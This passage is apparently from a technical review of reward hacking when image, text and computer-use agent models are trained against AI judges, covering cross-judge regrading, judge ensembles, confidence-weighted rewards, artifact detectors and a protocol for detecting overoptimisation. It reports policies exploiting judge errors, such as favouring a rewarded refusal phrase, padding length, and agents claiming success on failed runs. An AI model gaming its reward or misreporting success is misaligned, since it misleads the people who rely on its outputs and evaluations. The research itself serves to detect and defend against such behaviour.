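Yao and colleagues also tried rewarding policies for citing visual evidence. On the safety questions, where a program checked for keywords, this raised the hacking rate by two to three percentage points at every model size. On the chart questions, where Qwen3-VL-235B checked the evidence, it lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the difference to the reliability of the check, but the tasks also differed. If Qwen3-VL-235B also classified the final chart answers, it was no longer a held-out judge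 for that run.

The choice of algorithm also affects how often a policy exploits its reward. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned 5 points and every other answer lost 1. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, so a test that finds no hacking with one algorithm may still find it with another.

These policies and the oracle were all Qwen models. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle's biases may affect the rates. Human ratings of a few hundred answers from before and after training would show how large that effect is.

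### Two regradings of text models

A team that has saved its outputs can regrade them with a new judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) did this for a small language model that they had trained with different judges to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to 3,931 test questions, and then GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, graded the same answers using the same instructions.

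| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |

The two policies trained on GPT judges lost the most under GLM-5.3-Flash. If it were only stricter by a fixed amount, all five scores would have fallen equally. GPT-4o-mini scored the policies trained on GPT-4o and DeepSeek level, but GLM-5.3-Flash put the GPT-4o-trained policy almost five points behind. That policy had probably learned to write in ways that GPT models reward, with GPT-4o-mini sharing some of GPT-4o's preferences. GLM-5.3-Flash might also favour the style that DeepSeek encourages, which a third evaluator or human graders could test.

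The regrading doesn't show how much of the original improvement was real, because it left out the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini had scored that model at 25.7, so the policy trained on GPT-4o had gained about 7.8 points. If GLM-5.3-Flash scored the untrained model at 25, only 3.5 points of that gain would remain. If it scored the untrained model at 20.6, the whole gain would remain, and the policy trained on DeepSeek would have improved more than first reported.

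A change in answer length can also be detected without a judge. After training with the open-weight judge gpt-oss-120b, 97% of the policy's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, compared with 4% for the untrained model. The policy scored 6.5 points above the untrained model with a generous length limit, but 5.8 points below it on a subset of 1,000 questions with the tight limit. The gain therefore depended on length, but the extra text wasn't necessarily worthless, because cutting an answer short can remove useful content.

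Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, reached the more reassuring conclusion that their policy's gains were "not a result of judge overfitting". They trained a language model to find security flaws in code, with GPT-OSS-120B checking its explanations against a description of the real flaw. They based their conclusion on a comparison with a second judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which had played no part in the training. For the main measure, the policy has to find the flaw in a piece of code and also recognise that the repaired version no longer has it. The trained policy did this in 21.08% of attempts according to GPT-OSS-120B and in 20.89% according to Qwen3.5-122B, and the two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.854.

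A high kappa can't support that inference by itself, since judges also agree when they share errors. It also doesn't show whether agreement changed, because the paper gives no kappa for outputs from before reinforcement learning.

The nearly equal scores are better evidence, since a policy that exploited errors found only in GPT-OSS-120B should score higher with that judge. But there is no score from the more independent judge for the model before reinforcement learning. GPT-OSS-120B gave 14.95% to a version trained only on examples, so reinforcement learning seems to have added about six points. If the more independent judge had given that version 18%, its scores would show a gain of only about three points, and the final scores would be nearly equal only because that judge was more lenient.

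The researchers also checked 400 of GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts by hand and found one error. But the outputs it judged came from the model before training, so this check can't detect mistakes that the policy later learned to exploit. Large overfitting still seems unlikely, because the judge could compare each explanation with a reference description. Grading the earlier version with Qwen3.5-122B would have tested for overfitting directly, with little extra effort.

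### One trained image against the best of 16

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of automatic evaluators with people. It examines how many images the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium must draw to match one image from the public version trained with Flow-GRPO. For each prompt, the VLM InternVL3.5-8B was asked whether each of 16 images from the original model showed the prompt, and the image with the highest probability of a "yes" was selected.

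The training reward was the object detector used by the GenEval benchmark. The VLM acted only as a selector, and no policy was trained against it. The study therefore shows how training against a detector and selection by a VLM affect the evaluators used afterwards, but it can't measure what a VLM reward does to a policy.

Bhatnagar wrote 398 new prompts in the style of GenEval and used two automatic judges. The detector judge applied GenEval's rules and colour classifier to objects found by a different detector. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each prompt's objects, counts and positions. Under a plan written before the test images existed, an image counted as correct only if both judges passed it. By that rule, the best of 16 images was correct less often than a single image from the trained model, by 9.3 percentage points. But the judges' separate results disagreed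 about whether there was a gap, so people had to decide whether it was real.

For each prompt, one labeller judged the selected image and one image from a trained generator. Labellers couldn't see which generator had drawn an image, and they saw almost all images in random order. They marked each part of the prompt as true or false for the image, and an image counted as correct only if every part was true. Two labellers who judged the same 100 images agreed on 98 of them. The table shows the results for the same 796 images. Differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

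| Judged by | Best of 16 correct | Trained image correct | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 |

Human raters judged the trained generator better. Its lead was twice as large under the detector judge, which resembles the training reward, and disappeared under the VLM judge, which resembles the selector. The human labels make it possible to trace both errors.

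| | Best of 16 | Trained image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct images that the detector judge passed | 78.9% | 89.7% |
| Wrong images that the detector judge passed | 13.6% | 9.4% |
| Correct images that the VLM judge passed | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Wrong images that the VLM judge passed | 34.7% | 18.8% |

The detector judge's main error was rejecting correct images, and it did so at twice the rate for the original generator as for the trained one. Most of this difference came from prompts with colours. The detector judge and the training reward share a colour classifier, but replacing the classifier didn't remove the problem. The trained generator drew smaller objects, so larger objects don't explain the difference either. Training may have led the generator to draw correct images in a form that detectors recognise easily, which would inflate the measured gain even though the images are correct. Selection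 by the VLM might also have contributed, and a random sample of the original generator's images would have shown whether it did.

The VLM judge recognised correct images from both generators equally well, but it passed 34.7% of the wrong selected images, compared with 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained generator. Wrong images made up 29.6% of the selected images, so false passes added 0.347 × 29.6 = 10.3 points to their score. For the trained generator, 24.1% of images were wrong, so false passes added 0.188 × 24.1 = 4.5 points. The difference of almost six points is enough to cancel the gap in the human ratings.

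These false passes result from selection. A VLM had rated each selected image above 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have faults that VLMs overlook. For example, when a prompt asked for a mouse beside a bowl, the VLM judge accepted a picture with the mouse inside the bowl. Bhatnagar tried two more VLM judges, one from another family and one four times as large, and both passed the wrong selected images in the same way.

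The 95% interval for the human difference runs from −10.3 to −0.8, but after a correction for the study's many tests, only the VLM judge's deviation from people remains significant. The human comparison wasn't part of the original plan. A second comparison, planned before a new random sample was drawn from the images already generated, found a similar gap of 6.5 points. An earlier comparison on only 80 prompts found a gap of 1.3 points, with an interval from −8.8 to +6.3, but it was far too small to settle the question.

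The gap also varies sharply by type of prompt. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object left of another, people put the best of 16 almost 37 points behind. On the other 319 prompts, it was about two points ahead, which is within the margin of error. A person searching through eight images from the original generator found a correct one for only 52% of the position prompts, while a single image from the trained generator was correct for 92%. Training had improved the generator's ability to position objects in a way that selection often could not match. A cross-judge check that reports one average could miss both a large gain on one kind of prompt and a loss on another.

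With up to 128 attempts per prompt, the trained generator solved 20 prompts that the original did not, and missed three that the original solved. After 1,024 attempts, the original had solved half of the 20. So training mostly made rare successes common, and may have made new successes possible for some prompts. Selection also uses about 16 times as much compute per prompt, so the compute saved by training exceeds 1,000 GPU-hours of training after roughly 134,000 prompts.

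A policy trained against a VLM would face the same selection pressure as the selected images, but over thousands of steps. Its remaining errors would probably be ones that VLMs miss, and a second VLM might confirm an improvement that people can't see. The study doesn't test this, but the possibility is a good reason to choose a held-out judge that works differently from the training judge.

### A protocol for a training run

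1. **Choose the evaluators before training.** If a VLM supplies the reward, at least one held-out judge should be of a different kind, such as a detector, a text reader or a program that inspects the final state of a computer. If the reward is a detector, another detector is a poor choice. Check each evaluator against human ratings and against pairs of outputs that differ in one known defect.
2. **Set aside test prompts and save the base policy's outputs.** The prompts should cover each type of task separately. For image generators, use the same starting noise for every version, so that differences come from training.
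3. **Save checkpoints throughout the run.** Generate outputs for the same prompts from each one, and score them with all the judges, keeping their versions and instructions fixed.
4. **Plot each judge's gain over the base policy.** Put the gains on a common scale and compute intervals by resampling whole prompts. Training has probably gone too far where the reward still rises but the held-out gain has levelled off.
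5. **Measure what the judges might favour.** Length, colour saturation, the number of objects and the rate of refusals need no judge. Then look at the outputs whose reward rose most while the held-out score stayed the same or fell.
6. **Have people rate the optimised outputs blind.** Include the base policy, the final policy and the checkpoint that looks best. Hide the source, mix the order and have two people rate part of the sample. With about 400 prompts, the margin of error in Bhatnagar's comparison was nearly five points, so a few dozen prompts can reveal only large changes.
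7. **Compare the training judge's errors before and after training.** Among outputs that people call wrong, calculate the share that the judge passes for the base policy and for the trained one. If it passes 20% of the wrong images from the base policy and 45% of those from the trained policy, the remaining failures have shifted towards ones the judge can't detect.

If the team uses a held-out judge to choose the best checkpoint, the winning checkpoint's score is partly due to luck, so the final comparison needs new prompts and preferably human ratings.

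| Training judge | Held-out judge | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Higher | The policy has improved |
| Higher | Unchanged | Unchanged | The policy has learned errors specific to its training judge |
| Higher | Higher | Unchanged | The policy has learned errors that both judges share |
| Higher | Unchanged | Higher | The held-out judge can't see the improvement |

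Without the human column, the first and third rows look identical, and so do the second and fourth.

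## Do several judges, or a judge trained for the task, prevent overfitting?

Using several judges, or one trained for the task, can reduce overfitting, but neither removes errors that all the judges share or that the training labels contain.

### Combining the scores

Suppose judges A and B miss the melted book from the first example and score the image higher for its strong colours, while judge C may or may not detect the defect. All three give a sound image 0.8, and A and B give the melted one 0.9. The table shows the melted image's combined score for three possible scores from C. The combined score must be below 0.8 for training to favour the sound image.

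| Rule | C gives 0.3 | C gives 0.7 | C gives 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Vote on the better image | Melted wins 2–1 | Melted wins 2–1 | Melted wins 3–0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Mean, dropping images whose scores differ by more than 0.3 | Dropped | 0.83 | 0.90 |

A majority vote always follows the two flawed judges because it ignores how much lower C scores the worse output. The mean ranks the outputs correctly only if that gap is large. The minimum and the penalty for disagreement also work when the gap is small. All four rules fail if C shares the flaw.

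The stricter rules also give some good images low rewards. Suppose A and B rightly give 0.9 to a good image in an unusual style, and C wrongly gives it 0.3. The melted book received the same three scores in the first column, so every rule gives both images the same reward. With the minimum, if C scores everything 0.4 lower than the others, A and B hardly ever affect the reward, so a team should put the judges on a common scale before taking the minimum.

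Under GRPO, a dropped image gets an advantage of zero, so training makes it neither more nor less probable. This avoids rewarding the melted book, but it also gives the policy no signal to stop generating it.

### Why more judges soon stop helping

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023), two early studies of language models, tested ensembles of reward models. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), they found that ensembles often reduce overoptimisation. Models that already differed before they were trained to score outputs helped more than models that diverged only during that training. But the policy could still exploit failures that every member shared. Three fine-tuned copies of one Qwen model are therefore likely to make a weaker ensemble than three models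 with separate origins.

Afrin and Shihab, who also studied text models, express the limit as a formula. Suppose *J* judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean error is:

σ² [1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*]

The average score of *J* judges has the same variance as the average of *J* / [1 + (*J* − 1)ρ] independent judges, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.8, and adding more never raises the number above two. In a test with real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5, implying an average correlation of about 0.56.

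Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their errors that differs. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can reveal a shared error. Detecting one requires outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

If that evidence is another judge's score, any mistake in the score appears in the estimated error of every training judge, so it looks like an error they share. The figure of 1.5 independent judges was calculated relative to a held-out model, so it may be too pessimistic. Using two reference measures can remove this false shared error if their errors are independent of each other and of the judges. Two held-out models may not meet that condition. In one comparison, the scores of two such models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

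Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much error remains when someone generates *K* outputs and picks the one with the highest mean score across judges. On average, that score exceeds the output's true quality by at most √(2*v* ln *K*), apart from a constant offset for the prompt. If the errors are normally distributed, *v* is the variance of the judges' mean error.

| Judges, each with an error of 0.5 points (standard deviation) | Bound for 16 outputs | Bound for 1,024 outputs |
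|---|---|---|
| One | 1.18 | 1.86 |
| Five, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.44 |
| Five, independent errors | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The bound is higher for five correlated judges with 1,024 outputs than for one judge with 16, so searching more outputs can outweigh the benefit of extra judges. The loss in true quality relative to the best available output is at most twice the bound.

The result assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal-like distribution, and that the errors average zero over the outputs being searched. Reinforcement learning can break the second assumption by moving the policy towards outputs that the judges overrate. A version of the result for adaptive search requires the errors to still average zero given everything the search has already found. Afrin and Shihab say this version doesn't cover training in which that condition fails.

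The study compared several rules for combining the scores of five reward models on 120 maths problems, with 32 answers per problem. For 44 of the problems, at least one answer was correct. Using the mean score picked a correct answer for 12 problems, using the minimum score or the disagreement penalty did so for 13 each, and using the best single model did so for nine. None of these rules was reliably different from the mean. These counts are converted from the published averages.

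Using all five models instead of one gave about three more correct choices on average. It also reduced how much the chosen answer's score overstated its quality. The test used only one small generator, which rarely solved the problems, so it can't show which rule is best for images or agents.

### Using confidence and disagreement as a reward

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues put two judges into the training loop. Their method, RaRE, is text-only. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5. A program calculates the expected rating and its variance, then gives the judge a weight of:

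*c* = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge has an expected rating of 4.0 and a variance of 0.25, while another has an expected rating of 3.0 and a variance of 1.5. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.4. The combined rating is (0.8 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 3.0) / 1.2 = 3.67, compared with a plain mean of 3.5. Dividing by 5 gives a reward of 0.73.

RaRE also drops an answer when the ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale. For medical questions, the threshold was 30%, or 1.2 points. RaRE replaces the dropped answer's reward with the mean reward of the remaining answers in the group, so that answer's advantage is zero.

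The table shows scores on HealthBench, the medical test, with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator.

| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, dropping only | 0.295 |
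| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both (RaRE) | 0.364 |

The plain mean of two judges' scores did worse than the better judge alone. RaRE did best, including when the held-out judge GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the answers. A 100-step run cost $4.46 in judge fees, compared with $18.42 for GPT-4o alone and $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini alone. Querying two judges in turn roughly doubled the time needed to compute rewards.

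The size of the gain is uncertain. In a test of thresholds on 1,000 questions, Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.314 with no dropping. Dropping 2% of answers lowered the score to 0.273, while dropping 5% raised it to 0.330. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would hurt so much and 5% would help, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the pattern. The HealthBench intervals come from resampling questions and leave out this variation. On GPQA Diamond, a science test for which the researchers trained each method five times, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

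In the logs from four further runs, the program dropped 25% of answers because the judges disagreed. GPT-4o-mini was the more lenient judge, giving the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. If its leniency were constant, GRPO would cancel it, and dropping those answers would waste them. Subtracting each judge's mean for the group before measuring disagreement would avoid this.

But some of the leniency was selective. In one case, the checklist required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand. The answer argued the opposite, yet GPT-4o-mini's expected rating was 4.99, while the other judge's was 1.96. An expected rating so close to the maximum must have very little variance, so the mistaken judge got a weight of at least 0.96. Confidence weighting alone can't catch a mistake like this. Dropping the answer does, but as Liu and colleagues warn, it can also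 discard cases in which only one judge notices a safety problem.

### A judge for defects that other rewards miss

Another option is to add a judge for errors that the existing judges miss. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to detect bent rackets and duplicated limbs, which their other rewards had missed. They used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B without changing its parameters, and improved its instructions with about 200 labelled images.

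The first prompt was a short question: whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts. A program collected images that the judge misclassified, had a language model explain the errors and rewrite the instructions, and kept the versions that best predicted the labels. Under one resulting prompt, the judge has to check for irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is the probability that the judge answers "no", meaning no artifacts.

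On the 202 diagnostic pairs described earlier, ArtifactReward scored the sound image higher in 161 pairs, lower in 39 and the same in two. Counting ties as half correct gives an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for ImageReward, 0.65 for UnifiedReward and 0.53 for HPS. If the images used to tune the instructions overlap with the test pairs, the accuracy on new images will be lower.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to their earlier training runs. The table shows two scores from the WISE benchmark for the small generator.

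| Original reward | Realism, without / with ArtifactReward | Aesthetic quality, without / with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 / 0.576 | 0.612 / 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 / 0.555 | 0.440 / 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.475 / 0.560 | 0.506 / 0.510 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 / 0.577 | 0.596 / 0.521 |

Realism improved in every case. Aesthetic quality fell in both runs that included HPS, probably because ArtifactReward discouraged the strong colours that HPS encourages. With a seven-billion-parameter generator, training on HPS alone lowered realism from the untrained model's 0.547 to 0.475. Adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661.

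GPT-4o judged these improvements. It was not used in the reward, but it may miss some of the same defects as Qwen. Blind human ratings of images from before and after training would test that. On another benchmark, two fine-tuned models scored the images, and the gain in perceived quality ranged from 0.022 with HPS to 0.001 with HPS and Grounding DINO combined.

ArtifactReward also has to be used with the other rewards. A picture of an empty wall has few visible artifacts, so this judge could give it a high score whatever the prompt was. It made 39 errors on the diagnostic pairs, so it still misses some defects.

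### Training a judge on agreed verdicts

Sun and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd, a pair of open judges for computer-using agents, on verdicts from stronger models. They had found that a majority vote removed few errors, so they used agreement to select training data instead. Several strong judges assessed each recorded run with varying sets of screenshots. The researchers kept a run for training only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of runs passed this filter.

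Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on 96,600 examples of verdicts with written reasoning. They then trained them with GRPO on about 3,100 harder runs, mostly failures that looked like successes. The judge earned a reward of 1 for the agreed verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format and 0 for a format error. The table compares the models before and after both stages, using human labels from OSReward.

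| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted, hard subset | Failures caught, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.9% | 59.9% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.6% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92.4% | 74.5% | 83.7% | 36.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.0% | 86.2% | 68.6% | 60.1% |

Training made the judges much less lenient. If an agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts and the judges' recalls were the same as on the full set, 39% of the runs that OS-Shepherd-9B passed would be failures, compared with 62% for the original Qwen model. The 51,200 verdicts in a modest training run would cost about $68, versus roughly $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

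Much of the smaller judge's improvement on the hard subset came from a stricter threshold. Its accuracy rose from 39.4% to 60.2%, but its balanced accuracy rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B had a balanced accuracy of 67.9% without tuning.

The OS-Shepherd models were also stricter on three older benchmarks that were absent from their training data. On two of the three, they agreed with the checking programs more often than any other open judge did. This suggests that they learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

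Agreement filtering keeps any error that all the labelling judges share. Keeping only the runs that two leading judges on OSReward agree on would reduce label errors from about 11% to about 4%, by the earlier estimate. More judges would remove some of the remaining errors.

The reinforcement-learning stage could then reinforce such mistakes. If every labelling judge marked a failed run as successful because the agent claimed success, the new judge would receive full reward for giving the same label. Sun and colleagues inspected cases that the model had trouble learning and attributed the difficulty to the runs themselves, not to wrong labels. People could label a random sample of the runs on which the judges agreed to estimate how many shared errors remain.

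All these figures measure accuracy on recorded runs. OS-Shepherd passed more than 40% of the failures in the hard subset, and a policy trained against it could still learn to produce the kinds of failure that it passes.

### Rubrics, penalties and references

A rubric lists what a good output must contain. Explicit questions, like those Ban and colleagues added to their preference model, make a reward easier to inspect, but a judge can still fail to apply an explicit requirement, as in the bone-marrow case.

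Another approach is to penalize a known failure directly. Liu and colleagues added a length penalty when training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The average answer shrank from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on the 1,000-question test rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of that gain may come from the test's length limit, which had cut off 43% of the longer answers. A length penalty is harder to exploit than one based on another model's score because a program can measure length exactly, but there is no such simple measure for artifacts.

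A judge can compare the model's output with a reference. For questions with a known answer, the reference can be that answer. Yao and colleagues found that this lowered hacking rates but didn't eliminate hacking. For images, the reference can be a picture that the frozen base model drew for the same prompt. If the trained model draws a melted book where the base model drew an intact one, comparing the two side by side may reveal the decline in quality.

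A penalty that applies only when an image scores below the base model's image discourages losses of realism without rewarding the policy for pushing the realism score ever higher. Suppose the base image scores 0.7 for realism and four new images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The penalties are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so training discourages the last two images. Subtracting the base image's score from every reward wouldn't help, because GRPO cancels constant offsets. The penalty can't detect defects that the judge overlooks, and it doesn't penalize those that the base model already had.

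### Limiting drift, stopping early and retraining the judge

A drift penalty subtracts β times the KL divergence from the expected reward. If the policy could adjust every output's probability freely, the best policy under this objective would be:

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

Here π₀ is the base model. Suppose the judge scores the melted book 0.1 higher than a sound one. Training then multiplies the odds of the melted book relative to the sound one by 2.7 if β is 0.1, and by 148 if β is 0.02. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the effect of the judge's error, but it reduces the effect of a deserved 0.1 advantage just as much. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that such a penalty didn't measurably improve true quality at a given divergence. The penalty also requires running a frozen copy of the base model on the policy's outputs.

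Training fewer parameters also limits how much the model can change. Liu and colleagues tried LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, LoRA cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,629 and barely changed the score. But the score fell from 0.317 to 0.295 with DeepSeek as the judge, and from 0.330 to 0.295 with the Gemini and DeepSeek ensemble. LoRA removed most of the extra length, but also the advantage of the better rewards.

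Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged and ends training when a held-out measure stops improving. Checking ten saved versions on 400 prompts requires 4,000 extra outputs, each rated by every held-out judge. At the prices Sun and colleagues give for GPT-5.5, 4,000 verdicts on agent runs would cost about $180, plus the cost of running the agents. Stopping also ends learning on every kind of task, including those where the model is still improving.

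Retraining the judge addresses its errors directly. The team has people label a sample of recent outputs, concentrating on those with high rewards, then updates the judge and continues training the policy. The earlier experiment by Razin and colleagues supports this approach, because the reward model trained on the policy's own answers ranked them better.

Retraining a judge mainly takes human labour. At the 47 minutes per run that OSReward required, 200 agent runs would take about 157 hours to label. Images are much quicker to label, and ArtifactReward suggests that a few hundred labels can be enough to improve a judge's instructions. The team should use the old labels along with the new ones, since a judge updated only on recent failures may start passing earlier failures again. Each update also changes the meaning of the reward, so the team has to rescore saved outputs before comparing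 progress across judge versions. The policy will then train against the new judge's errors, so one round of retraining is seldom enough for a long training run.
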